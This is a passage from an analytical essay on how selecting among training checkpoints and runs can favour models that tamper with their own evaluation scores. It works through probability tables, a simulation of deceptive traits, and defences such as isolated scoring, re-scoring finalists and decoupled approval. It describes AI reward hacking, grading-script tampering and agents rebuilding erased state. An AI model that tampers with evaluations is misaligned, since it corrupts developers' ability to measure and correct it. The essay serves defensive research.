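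All these runs used small models in environments with known loopholes, and the figures measure hacking in general, not tampering with a held-out evaluation. They show that training can produce large differences between candidates, but not that runs of a large commercial model differ as much in their tendency to tamper.

Candidates can behave differently for reasons other than their weights. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five commercial and open models in text-based games with built-in opportunities to cheat. Models generally hacked more in harder games, and instructions to obey the rules reduced hacking without eliminating it. When a model kept its memory from one game to the next, it tended to hack again once it had done so before. Two candidates with the same tendency could then end up with very different records because one happened to cheat early and the other did not.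 Clearing the memory between evaluations would prevent this.

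## How many checkpoints and runs must be compared before the pressure matters?

If one candidate in a hundred is a carrier and carriers always outscore the other candidates, a developer who compares 69 independent candidates has an even chance of choosing a carrier. If tampering adds only a modest amount to the score, the chance is only about one in seven even with 1,000 candidates. Checkpoints from the same run are far from independent, so the number of runs usually matters more than the number of checkpoints.

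The one-in-a-hundred figure is only an illustration. Nobody has published how common carriers are among a commercial model's checkpoints, and cheating rates in experiments range from under 1% of passing attempts to most of them.

### When tampering always wins

Suppose own-score tampering adds so many points that any carrier beats every non-carrier. The developer then avoids a carrier only if none of the *N* candidates is one. For independent candidates this has probability (1 − *p*)ᴺ, so the chance of choosing a carrier is

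$$P=1-(1-p)^N$$

With *p* = 1%, that is 10% for 10 candidates, 50% for 69 and 95% for 299. The numbers scale almost exactly with the prevalence:

| Prevalence | Candidates for a 50% chance | Candidates for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 10% | 7 | 29 |

As a rule of thumb, it takes about 0.7/*p* candidates to reach an even chance and about 3/*p* to reach near-certainty. When only a few candidates are compared, the chance is roughly *Np*, so each extra candidate adds about *p*.

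### When tampering adds a modest amount

Now suppose that honest scores follow a bell curve, and that tampering moves a carrier's whole curve up by *d* standard deviations. Let *s* be the winning score, measured in standard deviations above the honest average. The heights of the two curves at *s* are proportional to exp(−(*s* − *d*)²/2) for carriers and exp(−*s*²/2) for the rest. Dividing one by the other gives the factor by which the winning score multiplies the odds of a carrier:

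$$\frac{P(\text{carrier}\mid s)}{P(\text{non-carrier}\mid s)}=\frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{\,ds-d^2/2}$$

This is the rising curve η(*s*) that the proposition by Africa and Mani requires, worked out for one particular shape of scores.

A quick estimate puts the expected highest score among *N* honest candidates in place of *s*. With *d* = 1 and *p* = 1%:

| Candidates | Expected highest honest score | Odds multiplied by | Chance of choosing a carrier | Chance if tampering always wins |
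|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.9 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 7.4 | 7% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 15.5 | 13.5% | over 99.9% |

Adding candidates raises the odds that the selected one is a carrier only slowly here, because the highest of *N* scores rises slowly. Going from 100 candidates to 1,000 raises the highest score by 0.73 standard deviations, which only doubles those odds.

The estimate is slightly low for two reasons. The winning score varies around its average, and a score above the average raises the chance by more than a score equally far below reduces it. Carriers also push the winning score up a little. Correcting for both would add about one percentage point or less to the figures in the table. The estimate is much less accurate for larger gains. With *d* = 2 and 20 candidates, it gives 5%, but a direct calculation gives about 10%, because a winning carrier usually scores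 well above the best honest candidate.

The bell curve is a bigger assumption. Tampering may fail most of the time but bring full marks when it works, in which case it raises a few scores a lot instead of shifting the whole curve. If carriers make up 1% of the candidates and each succeeds in one evaluation in ten, only 0.1% of candidates get a decisive gain. The average gain is small, yet with 1,000 candidates the chance that at least one carrier succeeds is 63%, compared with 13.5% in the table. The developer therefore needs to know how the gains are distributed as well as their average.

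#### How large is one standard deviation?

When candidates are nearly equal, a gain of *d* = 1 can be tiny. *I Know What I Don't Know* (2026) describes models that combine several pieces of evidence into a prediction. The researchers trained with seven random seeds in each subject area and used the seed with the highest validation accuracy for all later experiments. In compliance, academia, construction, finance and healthcare, the best seed beat the average of the seven by only 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points. The best of seven draws from a bell curve is expected to lie about 1.35 standard deviations above the average, so one standard deviation was probably 0.3 points or less. With candidates this close, a false gain of one point would exceed three standard deviations, and the candidate that received it would almost always be selected.

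Random measurement error has the opposite effect, because it widens the spread of scores that a false gain has to overcome. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, tested this on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. They submitted two identical copies of one model without telling the site's organisers. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points, and four other models ranked between them. A developer who kept the higher score would have gained 17 points from luck alone, and a carrier with a false gain of 17 points could easily have lost to a rival that had no false gain but scored high by chance.

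### Why runs count for more than checkpoints

Suppose a developer trains five runs, saves 40 checkpoints from each, and keeps the best of the 200. If each checkpoint independently had a 1% chance of being a carrier, and tampering were enough to guarantee selection, the developer would select a carrier 87% of the time. But if the tendency belongs to whole runs, so that each run has a 1% chance of producing only carriers and otherwise produces none, the 200 checkpoints count as only five candidates and the chance falls to 1 − 0.99⁵, or 4.9%.

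Between these extremes, a run may produce some carriers and some non-carriers. The table keeps the overall prevalence at 1% and changes only how the carriers are spread across runs. Within a run that produces carriers, it treats each checkpoint as a separate draw.

| Runs that produce any carriers | Carriers among those runs' checkpoints | Chance of at least one carrier in 200 | Equivalent number of independent candidates |
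|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 4.9% | 5 |
| 2% | 50% | 9.6% | 10 |
| 10% | 10% | 40% | 52 |
| 100% | 1% | 87% | 200 |

The last column is the effective number of candidates, which is the *N* that gives the same chance in the formula for independent candidates. A developer who knew only that 1% of all checkpoints were carriers could not tell whether the effective number was 5 or 200.

Research on reward hacking often treats the tendency to hack as a property of the run. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) mostly judges a safeguard by the percentage of training seeds whose run hacked. The paper counts a model as hacking once responses that exploit the loophole outnumber correct ones, and it uses runs long enough for the behaviour to settle if it appears at all. A percentage measured this way is the first column of the table, and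 it doesn't show how many of a run's checkpoints are carriers.

As with early stopping, comparing checkpoints only within a run can't favour a tendency that the whole run shares. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) trained agents for a text-based household game with 15 data recipes, one run for each. It saved 16 checkpoints per run and tested each checkpoint in 768 episodes, eight attempts at each of 96 games. It compared 240 checkpoints in total but chose the best separately within each run, so for a tendency shared by a whole run, each of the 15 choices effectively had only one candidate.

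#### Runs with the same starting point

Runs that start from the same model can also share a tendency to become carriers. Suppose one starting model in ten has a hidden tendency that makes 10% of the runs trained from it carriers, while the other nine never produce carriers. The average prevalence is again 1%. But if all of a developer's runs start from the same model, there is a 90% chance that none of them can become a carrier. The chance of selecting a carrier is 6.5% with ten runs and never exceeds 10%, however many runs the developer adds.

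Ordinary tests might not reveal how readily a model will learn to tamper. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) compares two early versions of OLMo-2, an open language model, that both answered 3.5% of a set of maths problems correctly. After further training that rewarded correct answers, their best scores were 8.5% and 55%. This difference was in mathematical ability, but a difference in readiness to learn tampering could be hidden in the same way.

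#### Tendencies that appear midway

If the tendency appears partway through a run and persists, selection within that run can favor the checkpoints that have it, and the false score makes more difference the later the tendency appears. In the earlier example, where it appeared halfway through, decisive tampering raised the chance of choosing a checkpoint with the tendency from 50% to 100%. If it appears only at the last of 40 equally able checkpoints, the chance rises from 2.5% to 100%.

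However, a developer who always uses the last checkpoint also gets a carrier in both cases. Choosing by score is worse than that rule only when a tendency comes and goes. Abilities do come and go during training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* reports 96 runs with random rewards, of which 35 reached 50% accuracy at some scheduled evaluation but only 15 ended at or above it. If a tendency to tamper were equally unstable and decided which checkpoint scored best, keeping the best-scoring checkpoint would yield a carrier in 36% of runs and keeping the last one in 16%.

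If a tendency persists, a developer needs to know how often it appears before the last checkpoint. Deng and colleagues try to predict the distribution of hacking onset for each training recipe before training starts. A reliable prediction would give the share of runs and the share of checkpoints affected by hacking during training.

### How many candidates developers compare

Developers seldom publish how many candidates they compared for a release, and the available figures count different things.

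Singh and colleagues came closest to counting rival versions of a commercial product. They sampled comparisons on Chatbot Arena between January and March 2025 and found 27 anonymous variants from Meta, tested shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google. Including the site's separate leaderboard for models that handle images brought Meta's total to 43. They think these counts are probably too low because they didn't track every specialised leaderboard.

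If each variant independently had a 1% chance of being a carrier, and a carrier was always chosen when there was one, the chance of choosing a carrier would be 24% among 27 variants and 35% among 43. But users' votes determine the scores on Chatbot Arena, so an ordinary chat model has no grading script to alter there. Variants of one model family also probably share most of their training, so they may not be independent. Singh and colleagues could not establish whether Meta released the highest-scoring variant, because they could not see the private variants' final scores.

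The paper's simulations show that a developer can gain by publishing only the best of several scores, but its figures for the gain conflict. It reports about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. If the scores follow a bell curve, the first figure implies a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second about 27, so the two can't describe the same simulation.

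#### Estimates from computing time

The best public evidence of how much experimentation goes into a language model is a record of computing time. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) analyses the development of Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Experiments, failed runs and other development work took 82.2% of the computing time. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a stage that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, the share was 97.1%, because the developers tried many approaches and the final runs were small. In reinforcement learning, it was 91% to 93%.

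Morrison and colleagues don't give the number of runs, but it can be roughly estimated from the shares. If every trial had been as large as a final run, there would have been about 33 trials per final run in DPO and 10 to 13 in reinforcement learning. The true numbers could be much larger if most trials were short. With 34 independent candidates (33 trials and the final run), the formula for decisive tampering gives 29% at a prevalence of 1%.

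*Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) studied Moshi, a speech model that the French laboratory Kyutai developed over nine months. The project's log lists 3,534 training runs, excluding those for the language model on which Moshi is built. Of the listed runs, 1,472 failed and 80 were ablations, which remove or change one part of a system to see what it contributes. About 42% of all listed runs took less than one day on a single graphics processor, while 19 took more than three years of processor time each.

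These 3,534 runs trained different parts of the system at different stages, and many only served to find bugs, so they were never all candidates in a single choice. The final runs took less than 4% of the computing time. In the first stage of training the main model, the final run took 3.9%, so the stage's total was equivalent to about 26 runs of that size. In the second stage, the final run took 0.9%, so the total was equivalent to about 110 such runs.

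#### Choosing weights or choosing a recipe

A large number of trials matters less if the developer keeps only the training settings and not the weights. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a DPO stage in which the developers varied the learning rate and the amount of data to find the best checkpoints on their evaluation suite, and also informally inspected each checkpoint's answers. They were choosing between sets of weights, so a checkpoint with a tendency to tamper with evaluations could pass it on directly.

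Small trial models usually help a developer choose a recipe for a larger one. *Signal and Noise* (2025) evaluates 465 models that represent stages of such decisions. They include 225 small models trained on 25 data recipes, 20 that differ only in their random seed or the order of their data, and the last 30 checkpoints from each of four larger runs. If a small model tampered and its recipe was chosen, the developer would train a new model from scratch on that recipe. The new model would inherit the tendency only if the recipe tends to produce it. A tendency that came from the trial model's random seed would not carry over, because the new model doesn't reuse the trial model's weights.

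### Repeated rounds of selection

In population-based training, a small advantage can build up. If a carrier is *w* times as likely to be copied as a non-carrier, each round multiplies the odds of carriers in the population by *w*:

$$\text{odds after }R\text{ rounds}=\frac{p}{1-p}\,w^R$$

A prevalence of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, so carriers reach half the population when *wᴿ* = 99.

| Selection pressure per round | Rounds to go from 1% to 50% |
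|---|---|
| 1.05 | 94 |
| 1.2 | 25 |
| 2 | 7 |
| 10 | 2 |

This calculation assumes a large population, a constant advantage and perfect inheritance. If the training between rounds removes the tendency from some carriers, a weak advantage may never spread it to most of the population. For example, if each round of training removes the tendency from 10% of carriers and creates no new ones, selection with *w* = 1.2 raises the prevalence to 40% at most, where each round's gain equals its loss. With *w* = 2 the limit is 80%. If the loss per round exceeds one sixth, an advantage of 1.2 cannot increase the prevalence at all.

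The odds of selecting a carrier stop multiplying if the developer picks a single checkpoint and trains all the next candidates from it, because either all of those candidates descend from a carrier or none of them does. The chance that a candidate newly acquires the tendency can still accumulate across stages. Morrison and colleagues count at least six major development cycles in Olmo 3, one for each stage, such as DPO. Suppose a developer compares ten independent candidates in each of six stages, each candidate has a 1% chance of acquiring the tendency in that stage, tampering always wins, and the tendency persists. The final model is then a carrier with probability 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or 45%, compared with 10% after one stage. This is close to a worst case, since later training could remove the tendency and models in the earliest stages have little ability to act on a computer.

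#### When chance outweighs a small advantage

In a small population, a carrier with an advantage can still die out by bad luck. The biologist Motoo Kimura worked out in 1962 how likely a gene is to take over a whole population, an outcome called fixation. For a population of size *N*, a starting share *p* and an advantage *s* (so that *w* = 1 + *s*), the probability is approximately

$$u(p)=\frac{1-e^{-2Nsp}}{1-e^{-2Ns}}$$

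*The look-ahead effect of phenotypic mutations* gives the formula in this form. With no advantage, *u* equals *p*, so a single carrier takes over with probability 1/*N*. Servajean and Bitbol (2023) point out in *Impact of population size on early adaptation in rugged fitness landscapes* that the approximation strictly holds only for large populations and small advantages.

Here is the result for a single carrier in a population of learners:

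| Advantage | 20 learners | 1,000 learners |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 6% | 2% |
| 5% | 11% | 10% |
| 20% | 33% | 33% |

An advantage of 1% hardly matters among 20 learners, but among 1,000 it makes takeover about 20 times as likely as it would be by chance alone. Selection begins to outweigh chance when the number of learners times the advantage (*Ns*) exceeds about 1, which for 20 learners means an advantage of about 5%. This may be another reason the largest populations in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues favoured cooperation most.

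A larger population also tends to start with more carriers. With 1,000 learners, a prevalence of 1% means ten carriers, and an advantage of 20% then leads to takeover 98% of the time.

The exact figures depend on how unequally the copies are distributed. Servajean and Bitbol also give an exact formula for the Moran model, in which one individual reproduces and one dies at each step:

$$u=\frac{1-(1+s)^{-1}}{1-(1+s)^{-N}}$$

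For one carrier among 20 with an advantage of 20%, this gives 17%, about half of Kimura's figure, because the number of offspring varies more by chance. *Bounds for survival probabilities in supercritical Galton-Watson processes* accounts for this variation with an effective population size, which is the actual size divided by the ratio of the variance in offspring number to its mean. With 1,000 individuals and an advantage of 10%, a single mutant takes over more than 18% of the time when the variance equals the mean, and 4% of the time when the variance is five times the mean. In population-based training, noisy scores would similarly lower a better learner's chance of taking over if they led the software to copy some learners many times by chance.

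Neither model matches population-based training exactly. When copies from the top fifth of learners replace the bottom fifth, a learner gains nothing from a small improvement within the middle of the ranking. Training also usually ends after a fixed time, whether or not one lineage has taken over.

### A simulation of deceptive traits over generations

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, applied repeated selection to models that score well without being good. Each model was a collection of "beliefs" rather than a neural network, and each belief had one number for its score on an alignment test and another for its real value to the world. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it scores well but has negative value. In every generation, models with higher test scores were more likely to become parents.

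One version drew beliefs from benign, neutral and deceptive groups. It had no mutation, so the simulation could only spread or lose existing beliefs. When the deceptive group supplied 10% of the beliefs at the start, the final share of deceptive beliefs averaged 31.8% over 50 simulations, with a standard deviation of 6.3 percentage points. When it supplied 50%, the final share was 55.3%.

The rise from 0.1 to 0.318 overstates the effect of selection. The 0.1 is the share of beliefs drawn from the deceptive group, while the 0.318 includes every belief with a good score and a negative value, even those from the neutral group. Because the neutral group's average value was only slightly positive, some of its beliefs probably met the definition of deceptive before any selection.

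A simpler version allows a fairer comparison. When test score and real value were unrelated, the expected starting share was 0.25, from Eicher's formula

$$R=\frac14-\frac{\arcsin\rho}{2\pi}$$

where ρ is the correlation between the two numbers. The final share averaged 0.347. This is a real increase, but not because deceptive beliefs beat benign ones. Selection removed beliefs with poor test scores, and so benefited deceptive and benign beliefs alike. The same is true of the version with three groups, where the deceptive and benign groups had the same average test score and only the neutral one scored lower.

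In the simpler version, stronger selection had little effect on the final share of deceptive beliefs, which stayed between 0.190 and 0.214 across the range Eicher tested. It mainly brought the population to its final state sooner. Eicher attributes most of the change in the simulations without mutation to chance and the starting conditions. When mutation replaced some inherited beliefs with random ones, stronger selection raised test scores much further, and real value fell slightly.

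Eicher acknowledges that the simulation treats beliefs as separate items with fixed values, and that its starting distributions may not resemble real models. The simulation also contains no tampering, because a belief's test score never depends on an act that changes the test. The 0.318 figure is therefore not an estimate of how common carriers would become, but the simulation illustrates how a test can leave harmful traits in place when they score as well as good ones.

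### How much information one choice can add

Selecting among *N* candidates makes the final model at most *N* times as likely to have any given property. The selected model can have the property only if at least one candidate does, and if each candidate has it with probability *p*, the chance of that is at most *Np*. This bound holds for any selection rule, even if the candidates aren't independent.

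Choosing one of *N* candidates supplies at most log₂ *N* bits of information, where a bit is the answer to one yes/no question. That is 4.3 bits for 20 candidates, 7.6 for 200 and 10 for 1,000. If the 200 candidates are 40 checkpoints from each of five runs, and checkpoints from the same run behave alike, the choice supplies at most 2.3 bits about their behaviour.

Selecting among checkpoints and runs can favour a tendency that training has already produced, but it is hardly enough to build a complicated one. Suppose tampering with an evaluation takes 30 steps, each step has two equally likely options, and only one sequence works. A model acting at random would succeed about once in a billion attempts, and picking the best of 1,000 such models would raise the chance to about one in a million. But if training has already taught the models 29 of the steps, about half of them will get the last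 one right, so comparing a few is usually enough to find one that does.

Gradient training can draw on far more information. A run with 10,000 attempts marked pass or fail receives up to 10,000 bits, although it may use only a small part of them. Repeated selection also accumulates information if training or mutation creates new differences between rounds. Choosing among 20 candidates 25 times supplies at most 108 bits. In the game that Krueger and colleagues studied, a learner's whole policy was one adjustable number, so selection needed very little information to favour cooperation.

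## How can developers keep a tampered score from choosing the model?

Developers get the most protection if they compute and store scores where no candidate can reach them, then re-score several finalists on fresh tasks in a separate harness. Resetting the environment after each episode is also necessary, but on its own it can make a carrier more likely to be selected. Rotating candidates through different environments can reduce a carrier's advantage, but it leaves false scores in place.

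The arrangements differ because an arrangement can stop selection for tampering without making the scores true, and the reverse.

| Arrangement | Does it stop selection for tampering? | Does it make the scores true? |
|---|---|---|
| Reset the environment after each episode | No, own-score tampering still works | For every candidate except the tamperer |
| Rotate candidates through environments | Only if the benefit arrives after the tamperer has moved on | No |
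| Compute and store scores out of the model's reach | Yes, if the model can't falsify the evidence either | Yes, as far as the test itself is sound |
| Re-score finalists on fresh tasks in a separate harness | Among the finalists, but not in choosing them | For the finalists only |

### Resetting the environment

In the earlier example, the four checkpoints have honest scores of 60, 62, 61 and 63, and only the third, C, tampers, which adds 10 points. When C's change to the grading script also helped every checkpoint tested after it, C won in a third of the possible testing orders. If the developer restores the script after every episode, C can still alter it during its own episodes, so it scores 71. The others get their honest scores, and C wins in every order.

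The reset corrected every score except C's, but it also raised the chance of selecting a carrier from 33% to 100%. It is still useful because discarding C is now enough to fix the comparison. However, developers also need a way to stop a model from tampering with its own score.

A reset also restores only what the developer includes in it. It doesn't change the weights, so agents may rebuild what it erases, as they did with the message board in the July 2026 incident.

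### Rotating candidates

Suppose the developer can't fully reset the environments and averages two evaluations of each checkpoint. C's change takes effect only after C's first evaluation ends, so it helps whichever candidate uses that environment next.

| Next to use C's environment | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C itself (no rotation) | 60 | 62 | **66** | 63 |
| A | **65** | 62 | 61 | 63 |
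| B | 60 | **67** | 61 | 63 |
| D | 60 | 62 | 61 | **68** |

With rotation, the developer never selects C. Context swapping had a similar effect in the game that Krueger and colleagues studied. But every row still contains a false score, and in the second row the developer selects A, the weakest of the four.

Rotation doesn't help if the change takes effect at once, because C then tampers in both of its environments and averages 71, while D can score at most 68. Rotation also fails if the next candidate is a later checkpoint of C's own run, since the points then go to another probable carrier. If the reset is complete, the next candidate has nothing to inherit, so rotation adds nothing.

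### Keeping the scores out of reach

If the developer's software computes the scores on a separate machine and stores them where no candidate can alter them, every candidate, including C, gets its honest score, and D wins. Of the four arrangements, only this one can remove own-score and lasting tampering from the first comparison.

The scorer needs evidence of what the model did, and that evidence often comes from the environment the model worked in. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, hiding the checking functions didn't protect the score, because the detector relied on markers that the agent's own code wrote. A safer design takes only the finished work out and tests it in a clean copy of the environment.

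Developers can also have the scorer treat missing evidence as a failure, so that a missing result can't raise a score. In both GenProg and the Darwin Gödel Machine, missing evidence led to a perfect score. In the harness study, Zhang and colleagues count a software issue as solved only if the model explicitly submits a patch that resolves it, and they count an unsubmitted attempt as a failure.

Write-once storage, which lets software add records but not change them, protects a score after it has been recorded. If the score was false when recorded, the storage preserves it.

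Isolation also can't repair a weak test. An isolated scorer would still have passed the memorised answers in the experiments by Jiang and colleagues.

### Re-scoring the finalists

A developer can re-score the winning checkpoint on new tasks in another harness and see whether its score drops. A drop alone doesn't show tampering, because the score usually drops even when the original wasn't tampered with.

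Suppose 20 candidates would each solve 60% of tasks in the long run, and the developer tests each on 150 tasks, the size of one test split in the harness study. The standard error, which is the typical distance between a measured success rate and the true one, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times 0.4}{150}}=0.040$$

or 4.0 percentage points. For 500 fresh tasks it is 2.2 points. The difference between the two scores has a standard error of

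$$\sqrt{4.0^2+2.2^2}\approx 4.6$$

points, so a 10-point inflation is about 2.2 standard errors. If the developer had picked one candidate before seeing any scores, an honest drop that large would occur only about 1.4% of the time.

But the developer picked the highest of 20 scores. Even without tampering, that score is expected to be about 67.5%, which is 1.87 standard errors above 60%. The luck that raised it doesn't carry over to fresh tasks, where the checkpoint's expected score is 60%. Regression to the mean therefore accounts for a drop of about 7.5 points.

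Without tampering, the selected checkpoint's score would still drop by 10 points or more about one time in five. If tampering had inflated the score by 10 points, it would drop by about 12 on average, because a tampered checkpoint is also more likely to be selected when chance raises its score. The two ranges overlap too much for a drop alone to prove tampering.

The expected honest drop is smaller if all the candidates take the same 150 tasks, because they then share some of their luck (an easy set of tasks raises every score). If half of the variance is shared, the winner's expected advantage from luck falls to 5.3 points. The drop is also smaller if some candidates really are better than others. If their true success rates have a standard deviation of 3 points, the winner's first score is expected to be 9.3 points above average, and 6.0 of those points are luck.

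#### A comparison that can detect tampering

The developer can avoid this problem by running the winner on the same fresh tasks in both the original and new harnesses. These tasks played no part in the selection, so luck on the original tasks can't affect the comparison. A candidate that doesn't tamper should do equally well in both harnesses, apart from random error and any differences between the harnesses. With 500 tasks in each, the difference has a standard error of about 3.1 points, so a 10-point inflation is 3.2 standard errors. The standard error would probably be smaller, because both harnesses use the same tasks.

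The two harnesses might differ in ways unrelated to tampering, such as a shorter time limit, so the developer should run several other candidates in both. If all the candidates score 10 points lower in the new harness, the new harness may be stricter, or a lasting change to the old one may be inflating all their scores. If only the winner scores lower, something about its weights probably interacts with the old harness, and the developer can read its transcripts to find out whether that was tampering.

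Matching scores on the two harnesses don't prove that the selected checkpoint didn't tamper. If both harnesses have the same weakness, tampering can raise a checkpoint's score equally on both, so the second harness should share as little code and infrastructure with the first as possible.

#### Who reaches the final

Re-scoring can't bring back a candidate that the first scores eliminated. If the developer re-scores only C, they learn that its real score is 61 but have no other new score to compare it with. Re-scoring the top two gives C 61 and D 63, so the developer selects D.

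A longer list of candidates can have the same problem. If three of 20 candidates are carriers and their false gains rank them above the rest, a shortlist of three will contain only carriers. Even if their fresh scores are accurate, the chosen model will be a carrier. A longer shortlist would help, as would reserving a few places for candidates drawn at random.

Luck also affects the second comparison. If five equally good finalists are each tested on 500 fresh tasks, the top score is expected to be about 2.5 points too high. A developer who wants an unbiased figure for the chosen model needs one more test that doesn't affect the choice.

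### Decoupled approval

Developers can also break the link between tampering and reward during training. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to do this even when the model can alter all of its feedback.

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses feedback on the action the model takes, so an action that alters the feedback is credited with the altered result. Decoupled approval samples two actions independently from the same policy. The model carries out one, and a supervisor rates the other, called the query. Training then makes the query more or less likely according to its rating.

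Suppose a model is equally likely to repair a program, which the supervisor rates 1, or to tamper, which the supervisor rates 0. Tampering adds 10 to whatever rating arrives at that step. Ordinary training would record 1 for the repair and 10 for tampering. Decoupled approval gives these ratings:

| Query | If the model repairs | If the model tampers | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | 1 | 11 | 6 |
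| Tamper | 0 | 10 | 5 |

The extra 10 points go to each query equally often, so the repair is ahead by one point on average, as it would be without tampering.

The proof follows the same reasoning. Let *k* be the query, δ(*s*, *k*) its honest rating in situation *s*, and *c* the amount that tampering adds. The average update is

$$E\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]=E\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]+E[c]\,E\big[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]$$

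Here π is the policy, and ∇ log π(*k* | *s*) is the direction in which to move the weights to make *k* more likely. The last term splits into two averages because the action that causes *c* is independent of the query. The average of ∇ log π is zero because the probabilities of all actions sum to one, so the last term vanishes and only the honest rating is left.

The supervisor doesn't have to recognise tampering in the altered feedback, which is useful because some tampering may be hard to spot. Uesato and colleagues tested the method in REALab, a simulated 3D environment for studying tampering. Standard algorithms learned to tamper, while the decoupled ones avoided it and still performed well on the task.

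The guarantee holds only if tampering adds the same amount to every query's rating in a given situation. If tampering raised the rating only for queries about tampering, the extra points would no longer cancel. If it replaced every rating with a constant, the model would learn nothing. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that many realistic forms of tampering don't fit their assumption. They also assume that the supervisor can judge an action's long-term consequences in advance.

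Decoupled approval doesn't protect checkpoint selection because it doesn't correct the false ratings. In the example, a checkpoint that always repairs has an average rating of 1, and one that always tampers has an average of 10. Training would push the weights towards repairing, but a developer who selected by highest average rating would choose the checkpoint that tampers. Rotation is the closest equivalent for checkpoints, since it also directs the benefit of tampering elsewhere without correcting the scores.

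#### A later method that screens experience

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) describes another approach, which is to test whether a learner should train on a suspicious experience. When a reward differs enough from what the learner's reward model predicts, the software trains two copies of the learner for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without it. An evaluator based on what the learner has valued so far then scores both copies. The learner keeps the experience only if the copy that used it scores at least as well as the other.

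This is a small checkpoint comparison. The software freezes the evaluator beforehand, so the new experience can't change it. If the evaluator's error is never more than ε, accepting an experience can lower the forecast true performance by at most 2ε compared with rejecting it.

Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on four grid games and three simulated robot tasks, with ten seeds each. In one robot task, a hidden button gave 50 extra points if the arm stayed in a small region for 15 frames. Ordinary learners exploited such bonuses, but learners with screening reached final performance comparable to a learner trained on the true reward.

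The evaluator must first learn from experiences without reward hacking. For the grid games, these came from versions with the loophole removed. In one game, a bucket made every tomato plant look watered, so the evaluator received a model of the game without that illusion. A developer of language models would have to find a similarly trustworthy starting point, and training two copies for each check would cost much more than in the grid games.

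### What OpenAI has committed to

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about risk, as used in other safety-critical industries, but OpenAI calls that standard aspirational.

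Under its guidelines, OpenAI wants to keep unalterable records of agents' interactions during reinforcement learning, evaluation and internal deployment, 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* mentions write-once storage as one option. With such records, a developer could regrade old attempts and work out which candidates a change might have affected.

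Even a developer who preserves every transcript could still select a model by a false score. Neither article mentions a rule for storing scores or choosing between checkpoints. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* comes closest, saying that developers should be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading, and remove the effects. If a carrier had graded other candidates, a developer could use such tracing to find the scores that need replacing.

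In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi writes that the guidelines also cover evaluation gaming and the ability to roll back a run. The post quotes a Wall Street Journal report on OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests and was more deceptive. OpenAI hopes to train further models from the same base model. That would discard tendencies that arose in Astra's later training, but not any the base model already had.

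Since the July incident, OpenAI has also strengthened the isolation of untrusted code and removed potentially vulnerable shared services, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). This should make it harder for one run to affect another. But any lasting change still possible inside a run's own environment would then benefit only that run, so the resets within each run still matter.

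In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) added that each model needs one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to escape their environments or contact agents they should be isolated from. These tests can reveal ways to tamper that would have lasting effects, but a model can raise its own score without escaping or contacting other agents.

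Outside assessors may be able to check more. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will get access to internal resources, including checkpoints and evaluation data, depending on what each assessment needs. Apollo's terms, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, include selected training checkpoints, relevant evaluation results and records of interventions in training. Apollo will examine four claims, including that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions. None of the four specifically concerns the choice between checkpoints, but if Apollo receives checkpoints that OpenAI rejected, it could re-score them alongside the one OpenAI kept.
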